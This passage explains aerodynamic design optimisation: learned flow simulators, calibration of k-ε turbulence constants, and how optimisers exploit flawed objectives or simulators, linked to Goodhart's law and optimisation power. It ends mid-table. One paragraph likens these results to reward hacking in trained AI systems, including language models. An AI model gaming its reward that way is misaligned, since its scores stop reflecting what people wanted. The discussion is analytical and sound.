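A surrogate can also predict the whole flow instead of just the score. Engineers run an ordinary simulator on many shapes, train a neural network to reproduce the results, and then search using the network. Software can differentiate a neural network by backpropagation, so this approach can provide gradients even when the original simulator does not.

Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, did this at DeepMind with graph networks. In a graph network for airflow, each mesh point holds a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it using the numbers at neighbouring points. After 20 such updates, the network outputs the pressure and a turbulence quantity at every point, from which the program calculates lift and drag. The team trained it on 10,000 randomly deformed airfoils that they had run through the flow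 solver OpenFOAM. Each round of the search then consisted of four steps:

1. Deform the airfoil and its mesh according to ten design variables.
2. Predict the flow with the network.
3. Calculate the drag, plus penalties for changing the lift or leaving the allowed range of areas.
4. Backpropagate from that score to the ten variables, and adjust them.

DAFoam, which uses the adjoint method, provided the comparison. The drag figures below are in drag counts.

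| Method | Drag | Time | Hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAFoam | 190.2 | 1,021 seconds | 8-core workstation |
| One network | 191.9 | 21 seconds | One GPU |
| Five networks, gradients averaged | 189.8 | 62 seconds | One GPU |

The designs are about equally good. The five-network result has 0.4 counts less drag than DAFoam's, but the lift was only approximately fixed, so the difference is not evidence of a better airfoil. The speed-up is 16 to 49 times, on different hardware and without counting the training data. DAFoam needed only about 20 rounds, so the 10,000 training simulations probably took as much computing as more than a hundred ordinary optimisations, and a learned simulator like this saves computing only if engineers use it many times.

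The gradients mattered much more on a larger problem. Allen and colleagues had a program shape a landscape, described by 625 heights, to steer a stream of water into pools or in a chosen direction. Gradient search through a learned simulator solved these tasks. The cross-entropy method, a gradient-free relative of evolution strategies, scored 30 to 85 times worse with the same simulator. Changing a few heights at random barely affects where the water ends up, so the scores do little to guide such a search. Gradients can also fail to guide a search. In another task, the program had to bend a tool to catch falling water. When the water missed the tool entirely, small changes to the tool made no difference, so the gradient was zero.

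Engineers can reuse a learned simulator for a new objective because it models how fluid moves. In the tool task, the network had been trained only on water hitting one to four straight segments, but it still worked for long curved tools. Allen and colleagues suspect that it had learned local rules for collisions. Unlike the surrogate in Bayesian optimisation, the network stays fixed during the search, so its errors are not corrected, and the search may favour designs that score well only because of those errors.

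Neural operators also predict whole flows. Shukla, Oommen and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Operators Can Serve as Accurate Surrogates for Shape Optimization*, used one called DeepONet, which combines two networks. One takes the airfoil's shape and outputs 50 coefficients. The other takes a position in the air and outputs 50 values, one for each coefficient. Multiplying each value by its coefficient and adding the products gives, for example, the pressure at that position. The team trained the model on 40 airfoils and tested it on ten others. Its errors in pressure, density and velocity on those ten were between 0.4% and 0.7%. Each evaluation took about 32,000 times less computation than a run of the original flow solver.

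That is a much larger speed-up than DeepMind's, but on a much easier problem. The problem had two design variables, the amount of camber (the curvature of the airfoil's centre line) and its position along the airfoil. The flow was slow and viscous enough to avoid turbulence. An expected-improvement search found the airfoil with the best ratio of lift to drag in 15 evaluations, so running the search on the original solver would have taken fewer simulations than the 40 used for training. The best airfoil was at the edge of the range covered by the training data, and Shukla and colleagues concluded that the true optimum lies outside it, where they had not tested the model.

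## Fitting a fluid simulation to measurements

Calibration adjusts a simulation's constants to reduce its mismatch with measurements. A common formula for the mismatch is

S(θ) = Σ [(yᵢ(θ) − zᵢ)/σᵢ]²

Here θ is the list of adjustable constants, zᵢ is a measurement, σᵢ is its typical error, and yᵢ(θ) is the simulator's value for the same quantity. Measurements with smaller errors count for more. Sapienza and colleagues note that a program can also fit unknown starting conditions or conditions at the edges of the simulated region. They regard fitting a model's parameters as the case closest to machine learning.

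### The k-ε model and its constants

*Quantifying model form uncertainty in Reynolds-averaged turbulence models* (2018) describes the k-ε model as the most common turbulence model in RANS simulations. It adds two unknowns at each point of the flow. The first, k, is the kinetic energy of the turbulent fluctuations per kilogram of fluid. The second, ε, is the rate at which viscosity turns that energy into heat. Together they give the eddy viscosity νₜ, which represents turbulent mixing as if the fluid had become more viscous:

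νₜ = Cμ k²/ε

dk/dt = P − ε + (spreading of k)

dε/dt = C₁(ε/k)P − C₂(ε/k)ε + (spreading of ε)

The rates of change are for a parcel of fluid moving with the mean flow, and P is the rate at which turbulence takes energy from that flow. Apart from its spreading term, the equation for k just adds the energy coming in at rate P and subtracts the energy leaving at rate ε. The equation for ε is much more of a guess. Its first two terms copy those of the k equation, each multiplied by ε/k to get the units right and by a constant to set the size. Two more constants, σₖ and σ_ε, control the spreading terms.

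The standard values date from 1974, when Launder and Spalding sought a single set of constants that would give "close simulation of a large variety of types of flow" in *The numerical computation of turbulent flows*. Xiao and Cinnella (2018), in *Quantification of Model Uncertainty in RANS Simulations*, trace each constant to a simple flow or an assumption.

| Constant | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
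| Cμ | 0.09 | In simple shear flows, the turbulent shear stress is about 0.3k, and 0.3² = 0.09 |
| C₁ | 1.44 | Balance of production and dissipation in uniform shear, matched only loosely |
| C₂ | 1.92 | Decay of turbulence behind a grid, matched only loosely |
| σₖ | 1.0 | Assumed to be near 1, without experimental support |
| σ_ε | 1.3 | Follows from the other constants and the velocity profile near a wall |

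Fifty years later, these values are still the usual starting point. OpenFOAM, an open-source flow program, bases its version on the 1974 paper, according to its documentation, *k-ε*. Ansys' *Standard k-ε Model*, from the manual of a widely used commercial program, reports that the default values work "fairly well" for many flows.

### One constant by hand

When air in a wind tunnel passes through a grid of bars, it becomes turbulent, and the turbulence dies away downstream. The mean flow is uniform, so P is zero, and the spreading terms are negligible. That leaves

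dk/dt = −ε and dε/dt = −C₂ε²/k

The solution is a power law, k = k₀(1 + t/t₀)⁻ⁿ, where k₀ is the energy at the start and t₀ is a constant time. The exponent n follows in four steps:

1. The first equation gives ε = (nk₀/t₀)(1 + t/t₀)⁻ⁿ⁻¹.
2. Differentiating this gives dε/dt = −(n + 1)ε/(t₀ + t).
3. Dividing ε² by k gives ε²/k = nε/(t₀ + t).
4. The second equation therefore requires n + 1 = C₂n, so n = 1/(C₂ − 1).

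An engineer can calibrate C₂ without a computer. If the energy falls by a factor of 5.66 while t₀ + t grows by a factor of four, then n = ln 5.66/ln 4 = 1.25, and C₂ = 1 + 1/1.25 = 1.80.

The standard value of 1.92 gives n = 1.09, but experiments show faster decay. In *A variable-coefficient model for decay of isotropic turbulence*, Zangeneh, Xue and colleagues (2026) cite wind-tunnel values of 1.25 from Comte-Bellot and Corrsin and 1.22 from Krogstad and Davidson. Xiao and Cinnella put most of the data near 1.3. Zangeneh and colleagues got 1.37 by running simulations that resolve every eddy and extrapolating to very high Reynolds numbers, where viscosity hardly affects the large eddies. The last column of the table uses the power law to show how much energy remains after 10k₀/ε₀, where k₀/ε₀ is the time the turbulence would take to lose all its energy at its initial rate.

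| Source of the value | n | C₂ | Energy left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | 1.09 | 1.92 | 8.0% |
| Krogstad and Davidson | 1.22 | 1.82 | 6.7% |
| Comte-Bellot and Corrsin | 1.25 | 1.80 | 6.4% |
| Most data, per Xiao and Cinnella | 1.3 | 1.77 | 6.0% |
| Zangeneh and colleagues | 1.37 | 1.73 | 5.5% |

The measured exponents differ partly because they depend on when the experimenter starts counting time, and partly because the turbulence may not yet have settled into a steady pattern of decay. Still, all of them imply a C₂ well below 1.92.

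### Why engineers keep 1.92

C₂ also affects flows that don't involve grids. In uniform shear, where the mean velocity changes at a constant rate across the flow, the model gives P/ε = (C₂ − 1)/(C₁ − 1). Near a wall, the mean velocity rises with the logarithm of distance. The von Kármán constant κ sets how steeply it rises, and the model gives κ² = σ_ε√Cμ(C₂ − C₁). Lowering C₂ to 1.77 without changing the other constants has mixed results.

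| Quantity | Usual or measured value | C₂ = 1.92 | C₂ = 1.77 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decay exponent n | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| P/ε in uniform shear | 1.33 to 1.75 | 2.09 | 1.75 |
| κ near a wall | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The change improves two rows but worsens the third, which matters a great deal for a wing because κ affects the computed friction. Raising σ_ε from 1.3 to 1.7 would bring κ back to 0.41 but also change how ε spreads in every other flow. The ratio C₂/C₁ affects how quickly a jet widens, so jets would need checking too. An engineer who knows where the standard model goes wrong may reasonably prefer it to new constants with unfamiliar errors.

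Numerical stability is another reason. When Edeling, Cinnella and Dwight calibrated the model in 2014, they fixed P/ε at 2.09 although they knew experiments tend to give about 1.7. The higher ratio kept C₂ near 1.92, where they expected the simulations to be more stable.

### Different flows, different constants

Bayesian calibration gives a probability for every possible value of the constants instead of a single best fit. Bayes' rule multiplies each value's probability before the measurement by the likelihood, which is how probable the measurement would be if that value were right. It then scales the results so that they add up to one.

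Suppose an engineer considers C₂ = 1.92 and C₂ = 1.80 equally likely, then finds that 6.6% of the energy is left at the time used in the table above, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. The two values predict 8.0% and 6.4%, which are 2.8 and 0.4 standard errors from the measurement. Their likelihoods are in the ratio 0.020 to 0.923, so the probability of 1.80 rises from 50% to 98%. This calculation assumes that the equations are exactly right. If they could be off by about one percentage point, the combined standard error is 1.12 points and the probability of 1.80 rises only to 68%.

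In *Bayesian estimates of parameter variability in the k − ε turbulence model*, Edeling, Cinnella and colleagues (2014) calibrated the model 13 times, allowing for errors in its equations. Each calibration used velocities measured in a different boundary layer, the layer of slowed air along a surface. The flows differed in whether the pressure fell downstream, which pushes the air along, or rose, which slows it and can make it break away from the surface. The most likely values of the model's constants varied significantly from flow to flow, even though all were boundary layers on flat plates.

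A follow-up paper, *Predictive RANS simulations via Bayesian Model-Scenario Averaging* (Edeling, Cinnella and Dwight, 2014), covered five turbulence models and 14 flows. The best model and the best constants for each model varied from flow to flow. The most elaborate model had no clear advantage over the simplest. The team concluded that tuning a fixed set of constants for a particular application "seems futile".

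That claim is probably too strong, because their own predictions reused constants from other flows. To predict each flow, they left out its data and averaged the predictions of all five models, using constants tuned to the other 13 flows. They gave more weight to flows on which the models agreed, which were often the ones most like the flow being predicted. The largest error was between 1% and 6% of the highest measured velocity for 12 of the 14 flows, but 14% and 29% for the two with the steepest rise in pressure. Tuned constants therefore seem to carry over to similar flows, but not to very different ones.

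### Compensating errors

A simple example shows why the best constants change. Suppose the true law is y = x², and an engineer fits y = cx. A measurement at x = 2 gives c = 2, and one at x = 3 gives c = 3, each with a perfect fit. The constant is making up for a missing factor of x, so neither value is a property of the world. If the engineer calibrated at x = 2, the model would predict 6 at x = 3, where the true answer is 9.

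Xiao and Cinnella interpret the turbulence results the same way, as constants shifting to offset faults in the equations. They warn that a physically correct value can give a worse fit than an incorrect one, so it is dangerous to treat a calibrated constant as an estimate of a real physical quantity.

A search can find the right constants when the equations are right. Kato and Obayashi showed this with a related method on a different turbulence model. They generated artificial "measurements" from the model itself using known constants, and the method recovered those constants. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that calibration methods are bad at finding the right constants, though it doesn't validate every method.

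A change in one constant can also offset a change in another. In uniform shear, the pair C₁ = 1.44, C₂ = 1.92 gives the same P/ε as the pair 1.37, 1.77, so measuring that ratio can't distinguish them. *Accelerated Bayesian calibration and uncertainty quantification of RANS turbulence model parameters* (2025) reports that the plausible values of C₁ and C₂ also rise and fall together for air near the ground. The paper recommends calibrating on larger and more varied data to avoid overfitting.

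A low mismatch is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has the physics right. An accurate prediction for a flow not used in the fitting is much better evidence, especially if the suspected errors would no longer cancel in that flow.

### Correcting the equations

Sometimes no reasonable constants make the simulation match the measurements. Xiao and Cinnella describe how Turgeon and colleagues studied flow over a backward-facing step, where the air separates and later reattaches. Varying all five k-ε constants within assumed ranges did not account for the difference between the simulation and the measurements.

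In 2016, Parish and Duraisamy proposed a way to correct the equations themselves, which they called field inversion and machine learning. The first step multiplies one term of the turbulence model, often a production term, by a correction β that can take a different value in every cell of the mesh. A program then minimises

S(β) = Σ [(yᵢ(β) − zᵢ)/σᵢ]² + Σ [(βⱼ − 1)/s]²

The first sum is the mismatch with the measurements. The second penalises departures from β = 1, the original model, and s sets how large a departure is acceptable. With 100,000 cells there are 100,000 unknowns, so the adjoint method is the natural way to get the gradient.

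The resulting map of β applies only to the flow that produced it. In the second step, a machine-learning model learns to predict β from local properties of the flow, such as the ratio of production to dissipation. Engineers can then add this correction to the simulator and use it on flows without measurements. Parish and Duraisamy tried the method on a simple equation with missing terms and then on turbulent flow in a channel. *Field Inversion Machine Learning for Time-Resolved Unsteady Flows in Airfoil Dynamic Stall* (2025) extends it to stalling airfoils. *Field Inversion Symbolic Regression with Embedded Equation Learner* (2026) looks for an explicit formula for the correction, which people can read and check.

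Field inversion can locate a model's errors more precisely than adjusting its constants can, but it also has far more freedom to match the measurements without correcting those errors. A few dozen measurements cannot determine 100,000 values, so many different maps of β may fit about equally well. The penalty selects the map closest to the original model, which may not be the most accurate one.

Zangeneh and colleagues took a similar two-step approach to C₂, but their correction varies over time instead of from place to place. They simulated turbulence in a box at five Reynolds numbers and calculated C₂ at each moment. As the turbulence decayed, C₂ rose sharply and then changed more slowly. When they added energy, C₂ fell below 1. They attribute this to the time energy takes to pass from large eddies to the small ones where viscosity removes it.

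They then replaced the constant with an equation for how C₂ changes:

dC₂/dt = A_D[(ε − P)/k](C_D − C₂) + A_F(P/k)(C_F − C₂)

In free decay, P is zero and C₂ drifts towards C_D, which is 1.73 at very high Reynolds numbers. When production balances dissipation, C₂ drifts towards C_F, which the team set to 1. The equation has ten adjustable parameters in place of one. The team fitted it to data from four of the five Reynolds numbers and tested it on the fifth, where it predicted k and ε much better than the standard model did. The fitted equation also worked when they fed in energy 50% faster or slower than in the fitted runs.

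These are real predictions, but only for flows of the same kind. When the team fed energy only into the large eddies, the steady value of C₂ differed substantially from 1, so C_F depends on how the turbulence gets its energy. The team has not yet tried the equation on a practical flow and expects that doing so would require retuning the whole k-ε model.

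## What happens when the objective or the simulator is wrong

A design optimiser improves the score it computes, even if that score no longer reflects what the engineers want. Objective exploitation means reaching a high score through this mismatch. The mismatch can arise when the objective omits a requirement, the simulator omits some of the physics, or the optimiser uses an approximation outside the range where it is accurate.

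### Drela's airfoils

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), Mark Drela tried to improve an airfoil he had designed by hand in 1987 for the Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. Such an aircraft mainly needs low drag at its normal lift, so the objective was to minimise drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. With only the lift fixed, the program produced a very thin airfoil that nobody could build. After several attempts, Drela also fixed the pitching moment, the thickness at two places, and the angles of the leading and trailing edges.

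The paper reports that the program, with 40 free variables, then cut the drag by 13%, but the printed drag coefficients, 0.0994 before and 0.0836 after, give a cut of 16%. The coefficients also seem to have a misplaced decimal point, because the paper's graph runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100.

Drela then calculated the drag at other lift coefficients. The new airfoil was better than the old one in a very narrow range around 1.25 and worse elsewhere. Adding design variables lowered the drag at 1.25 but narrowed that range, so for practical purposes the airfoil got worse.

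The cause was a small bump that the program had added to the surface. On this airfoil, the air next to the surface starts out flowing smoothly, then separates and leaves a pocket of slow air called a separation bubble. The flow above the bubble becomes turbulent and reattaches further back, and the mixing causes drag. The bump filled the bubble and reduced the mixing. But the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separates from the bump and forms a bigger bubble than on the original airfoil. At higher lift, turbulence starts well ahead of the bump, friction rises and the airfoil soon stalls.

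Drela next put more operating points into the objective, as a weighted average of the drag at each.

| Lift coefficients in the objective | Free variables | Bumps | Compared with the hand-designed airfoil |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | Better only very close to 1.25 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Better near those two values, worse in practice |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly better at lower lift, apart from the effect of the bumps |

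The optimiser added a bump to the wing surface where the separation bubble forms at each sampled lift coefficient. Between those lift coefficients, no bump was in the right place, so the drag rose.

The same thing happened near the speed of sound, where the program adjusts shock waves instead of bubbles. Drela optimised the RAE 2822 airfoil at Mach 0.74. With the thickness fixed at a single point, the drag fell by 40%, but the airfoil became thinner on average across the region that holds the wing's main structure. He replaced that constraint with a limit on how much the structure would strain when it bends. The drag coefficient fell from 0.0178 to 0.0112, a cut of 37%, and the shock disappeared, but the new airfoil had considerably more drag than the old one at lower Mach numbers. With four Mach numbers in the objective, the airfoil had four much milder bumps, and Drela thought it an attractive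 improvement apart from a few features such as a hollow underside.

Drela wrote that the six-bump airfoil shows the "almost devious cleverness" of an optimiser with many design variables, and that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could not have foreseen it. He also wrote that the optimiser gave the "demonstrably correct answer", and he blamed the problem statement. These remarks are compatible because the result can be clever, in using a real effect that an expert had not thought of using, even though ordinary descent produced it. According to the gradient at each sampled lift coefficient, raising the surface under the bubble would reduce the drag. The program had no information about the drag between those points or about what Drela wanted beyond the formula, so it could not have been devious in the sense of knowingly defeating his purpose.

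Drela stresses that the shortcomings of the problem statement were not apparent at the outset, so blaming it doesn't mean that he was careless. He found most of the shortcomings by looking at what the program produced.

### A hydrofoil optimised at one angle

A recent case looks similar but has a different main cause. *Improving Hydrofoil Efficiency Through Simulation-Driven Design Optimization* (Sikirica, Lučin and colleagues, 2026) studies the underwater wing that lifts a windsurfing board out of the water. The team scanned a real wing, designed a variant with winglets, and trained a neural network on 72 simulations. They then used the network to search for the winglet angle and wingspan that gave the best combination of lift and drag at a 0° angle of attack. Separately, they used the adjoint method to reshape both the optimised winglet design and the original wing. The table gives the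 lift-to-drag ratios.

| Wing | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6.39 | 10.47 | 4.95 | 3.07 | 2.30 |
| Winglet, before optimisation | 4.17 | 6.83 | 4.21 | 2.79 | 2.14 |
| Winglet, two variables optimised | 5.19 | 6.96 | 4.13 | 2.80 | 2.17 |
| Winglet, then reshaped by adjoint | 5.61 | 8.95 | 4.50 | 3.05 | 2.19 |
| Original, reshaped by adjoint | 5.93 | 12.35 | 5.64 | 3.38 | 2.31 |

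Optimising the winglet design improved the ratio by 24% at 0° but only 2% at 5°, and made it slightly worse at 10°. As in Drela's case, the gain was mostly at the sampled condition. But the optimised winglet was worse than the original wing at every angle in the table, including 0°, so optimising at a single angle can't fully explain the poor result. The winglet design was already much worse than the original wing before optimisation, and Sikirica and colleagues conclude that the winglet concept itself limited performance. They also blame the small number of variables.

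The last row of the table is more surprising, because the reshaped original is better from 5° upwards but worse at 0°, the only angle in its objective. This may be because the objective differs from the lift-to-drag ratio. The program minimised the drag coefficient minus half the lift coefficient, which improves whenever the added lift is more than twice the added drag. The ratio was already 6.39, so it improves only if the added lift is more than 6.39 times the added drag. Any change between those limits improves the objective but lowers the ratio.

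### A simulator without the right physics

Sometimes the objective is right but the simulator computes it wrongly. The program may then produce a shape that real air would separate from, as Lyu and colleagues saw with wings optimised in simulations that left out viscosity.

In *To CFD or Not to CFD?*, Adler, Gray and Martins measured how much such an omission can matter by comparing two flow programs that leave out different physics. XFOIL, a fast and widely used airfoil program, models the change from smooth to turbulent flow but not shock waves. ADflow solves the RANS equations and models shocks, but treats the flow along the surface as turbulent everywhere. They optimised airfoils with each program at Mach numbers from 0.1 to 0.8, then recalculated the drag of the XFOIL designs in ADflow.

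Airfoils optimised with XFOIL also performed well in ADflow up to about Mach 0.65. At Mach 0.8, they had more than four times the drag of the airfoil optimised with ADflow. The problem did not show up in XFOIL's results because its drag calculation leaves out the drag caused by shocks.

ADflow, the simulator that needed more computation, was not better at everything. In a second set of tests at Mach 0.3, XFOIL's designs had 20 to 25 fewer drag counts than ADflow's when measured with XFOIL, because their shapes delayed the start of turbulence, a benefit ADflow could not account for. However, some of XFOIL's designs for large, fast wings were so thick that the team expected real air to separate from them.

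An engineer who shapes an airfoil by hand can allow for a known weakness in the software. Adler and colleagues point out that an optimiser can't, because it works only from the numerical result.

### An approximation outside its range

An optimiser can easily push a learned surrogate beyond the kinds of design it was trained on. In *ShapeBench*, Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues (2026) ran several optimisers on a car with 20 shape variables, using a surrogate built from 12,000 flow simulations. The surrogate predicted very low drag for every optimiser's car, and all the cars had an unrealistic, drooping rear end. The team could not check the true drag because the original simulator needs a restricted licence. But methods as different as evolution strategies and searches guided by language models produced the same fault, which suggests that it came from the surrogate and the limits on the variables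 rather than from any one optimiser.

In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026), a surrogate made predictions for a family of saloon cars that was missing from its training data. The average error was 14.88%, and the R² score was −18.42. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A score of −18.42 means the typical error was about 4.4 times the typical difference between a car and the average car. The cars would still be ranked correctly if every prediction were off by the same amount, but a designer couldn't count on that.

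Simulators contain approximations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who use evolutionary search, including several in which the search found a flaw in the simulated physics.

| Goal | Flaw in the simulator | What the search found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creatures that swim fast | Errors built up during very quick movements | Creatures that twitched small body parts and gained free energy |
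| Soft robots that move along the ground | Robots with fewer cells got longer time steps | Tiny robots that sank into the ground between steps and moved along as the simulator pushed them out |
| Gentle braking for aircraft landing on a ship | Forces too large to store became zero | Enormous braking forces that counted as no force at all |
| Carbon structures with low energy | The energy formula allowed atoms to overlap | All the atoms at a single point |

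The physicists in the carbon project asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics. The programmers replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" After the physicists corrected the model, the search found another flaw, and they ended the collaboration.

These searches found the flaws without any description of them, by trying random changes and keeping whatever scored well. The collection shows that a simulator can work well for ordinary designs and still contain errors that a search will find. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Lehman and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions.

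### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this to optimisation, where the regularity is the link between a proxy (the score) and the goal it stands for. Following Manheim and Garrabrant, it lists four mechanisms by which this link can fail.

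A **regressional** failure occurs when the proxy is the goal plus some error, because the design with the best score probably has a lucky error as well as real quality. Suppose the designs' true drag and the surrogate's errors are independent and follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 3 counts. A design that scores 6 counts better than average is then really only 3 counts better, on average. Any surrogate with small, scattered errors has this problem.

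In the **extremal** case, the search reaches unusual designs for which the link between proxy and goal no longer holds. The drooping cars, the overflowing brakes and Drela's bumps all fit this case well. An ordinary smooth airfoil with low drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25 will usually have low drag at 1.2 as well, but the program found a bumpy airfoil for which that wasn't true.

In the **causal** case, the proxy and the goal tend to go together, but changing one does not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be good because they are informative, though making an answer longer does not make it more informative. Drela's thickness constraint on the RAE 2822 is the closest match. An airfoil that is thick at one point is usually thick around it too, but fixing the thickness at that one point did not preserve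 the thickness around it.

An **adversarial** failure occurs when someone or something actively manipulates the proxy. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes this as adversaries trying to game the metric. None of the cases above fits, because none of the programs represented the engineers' goal or treated the scoring as something to manipulate. Only the outcomes resemble cheating. AI researchers call similar outcomes reward hacking when they occur in systems trained on a reward, including language models.

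The harm a flawed proxy does depends partly on its largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is weak. In the example above, a better score still means a better design, but the real improvement is only half as large as it appears. If very large discrepancies are more common than very large true gains, the law can become strong, meaning that among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse result. A single kind of error can be enough to cause this. If one design in a thousand scores 100 counts too well, a random search of 5,000 designs has a 99% chance of including at least one.

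Leaving something out of the objective is not always harmful, but it can be. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about goals that compete for limited resources. If the score omits some of these goals, maximising it eventually drives them to their lowest possible values. This is roughly what happened to the outer part of the airliner wing, which the program thinned to the limit because the score omitted structural weight.

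In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, the score is x alone, neither can be negative, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. Maximising the score gives x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3, where the true value is 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at x = y = 2, where it is 4. A good starting design therefore has more to lose from an incomplete objective, and Drela started from a good airfoil. The example also shows why minimum thicknesses and similar limits matter, because they determine how far the program can sacrifice whatever the score leaves out.

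### More operating points

The obvious remedy for Drela's problem is multipoint design, which includes several operating points in the objective. Drela concluded from his tests that the number of points has to grow in proportion to the number of design variables, because more variables let the program shape smaller details, which can help at one point without helping at the next.

A made-up airfoil with two variables, a and b, shows the problem. Its drag at flight condition s is 100 + (a + bs − s²)² counts.

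| Conditions in the objective | Best a | Best b | Drag at s = 0 | Drag at s = 1 | Drag at s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 104.0 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | −⅓ | 2 | 100.1 | 100.4 | 100.1 |

With two variables and two conditions, the program can get a perfect score at both conditions and ignore the third. Adding the third condition worsens the result by about half a count in total at the first two and improves it by nearly four counts at s = 2.

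Li, Huyse and Padula (2001), in *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, proved a version of Drela's rule that with m free variables and fixed weights, avoiding this kind of over-fitting takes at least m + 1 operating points. At an optimum, the weighted gradients for the r sampled conditions sum to zero, so they point in at most r − 1 independent directions. If r is no larger than m, some change to the design is perpendicular to all of them. A small step of size t in that direction changes the drag at the sampled conditions only in proportion to t², but it can reduce the drag at some other condition in proportion to t.

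Each extra operating point needs its own flow and adjoint solves in every round. Optimising the airliner wing for one point took about 20,900 processor-hours. With 720 shape variables, the rule would require roughly 700 points, or about 15 million processor-hours.

### Robust optimisation

Robust optimisation aims for good performance across a range of conditions. Li and colleagues distinguish four versions of it: the least variation in performance, the best worst case, the best average, and a consistent improvement throughout the range. They wanted consistent improvement without using m + 1 points. In each round, their method searches for the smallest change in shape that reduces drag by the same percentage at every sampled Mach number, and stops when it can no longer make useful progress.

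They tested it on an airfoil with 20 variables and four Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8, using a simulator that ignores viscosity. For comparison, they ran ordinary multipoint design and a method that picks new Mach numbers at random in each round, so that the program can't tailor the shape to a fixed set. They then measured the drag at 24 Mach numbers.

| Method | Average cut in drag | Smallest cut at any Mach number |
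| --- | --- | --- |
| Multipoint, fixed Mach numbers | 81.1% | 46.2% |
| Random Mach numbers | 82.6% | 49.6% |
| Same percentage at every point | 69.7% | 1.4% |

Multipoint design produced dips in drag at the sampled Mach numbers, which the new method avoided. But the multipoint design had lower drag than the starting airfoil across the range, even with far fewer points than the proof requires. The proof shows only that a better trade-off exists, not that the design is bad. The starting airfoil also left a lot of room for improvement here, so even an over-fitted design could easily beat it.

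The consistent method has advantages when the starting design is already good. Padula and Li, in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*, describe it as a conservative option that improves the design gradually through small changes in shape. They also found that an engineer can let the program make larger changes by relaxing the requirement for improvement at every point. In their tests, random and fixed Mach numbers gave very similar results once the method required a reduction at each point.

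### Constraints and checks

A constraint usually takes little computing time, but someone has to know it is needed. Because they had seen the droop, Fazliani and colleagues could suggest a minimum clearance under the rear of the car that would rule it out. Smoothness constraints would remove Drela's bumps, but he warns that nobody knows in advance which limits are right, and that such constraints may exclude much better designs.

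Another option is to restrict the search to designs for which the surrogate's confidence is high. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026), an unconstrained search moved to airfoils for which the confidence was close to zero. With the constraint, confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%. This method depends on the confidence estimate being reliable for unfamiliar designs.

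*Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) reports that strict limits stopped one search from collapsing into bad shapes but also kept it from reaching better airfoils. A search using a surrogate trained on more relevant examples found an airfoil with a higher lift-to-drag ratio and a shape only slightly different from the original.

Engineers can also check the result in a better simulator, or at conditions the objective left out. Drela found the fault in his first airfoil by calculating its drag at other lift coefficients. When the search uses a learned surrogate, one check can take more processor time than the whole search. Fazliani and colleagues list 0.02 processor-hours for one evaluation of the car's surrogate and 90 for a full simulation, so a search with 3,000 surrogate evaluations would take 60 processor-hours.

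A check at the end shows only that a design has failed, and the engineers then have to change the problem and search again. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. Wing and car designers usually can't either, but they can run full simulations during the search and stop when the results diverge from the optimiser's scores. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* took this approach with the unfamiliar saloon cars. The team retrained the surrogate on 120 new samples and then ran full simulations at several stages of the search, which confirmed that the drag was falling.

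## Whether a design optimiser counts as intelligent

The answer depends on what "intelligent" means and on how much of the process counts as the optimiser. SNOPT is only the search routine. It becomes a system that improves one particular wing when combined with the flow simulator, the adjoint solver and the problem Lyu and colleagues wrote. Below, "the wing optimiser" means this combined system, because some definitions of intelligence treat it very differently from SNOPT alone.

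### Optimisation power

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, proposed measuring an optimiser by how unlikely chance would be to do as well. Applied to a wing, the method in *Optimization* has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline, which is a probability distribution over possible designs.
2. Rank the designs from best to worst, here by drag.
3. Find the probability p that a design drawn at random from the baseline is at least as good as the optimiser's result.
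4. Calculate log₂(1/p), which is the optimisation power in bits.

If one random design in a million would match the result, the optimiser's power is log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of random designs that would match.

*Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky's follow-up to *Optimization*, describes the baseline as the probabilities that would hold if no optimisation were going on. Those probabilities are hard to specify for wings, and the measured power depends enormously on the choice. Lyu and colleagues described their space of designs as a bowl. Suppose that every design within a distance r of the bottom is at least as good as the finished wing, and that the baseline spreads designs evenly through a ball of radius R around the same point. With n variables, volume grows as the nth power of the radius, so p = (r/R)ⁿ and the power is n log₂(R/r).

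| Baseline radius R | 18 variables | 192 variables | 720 variables |
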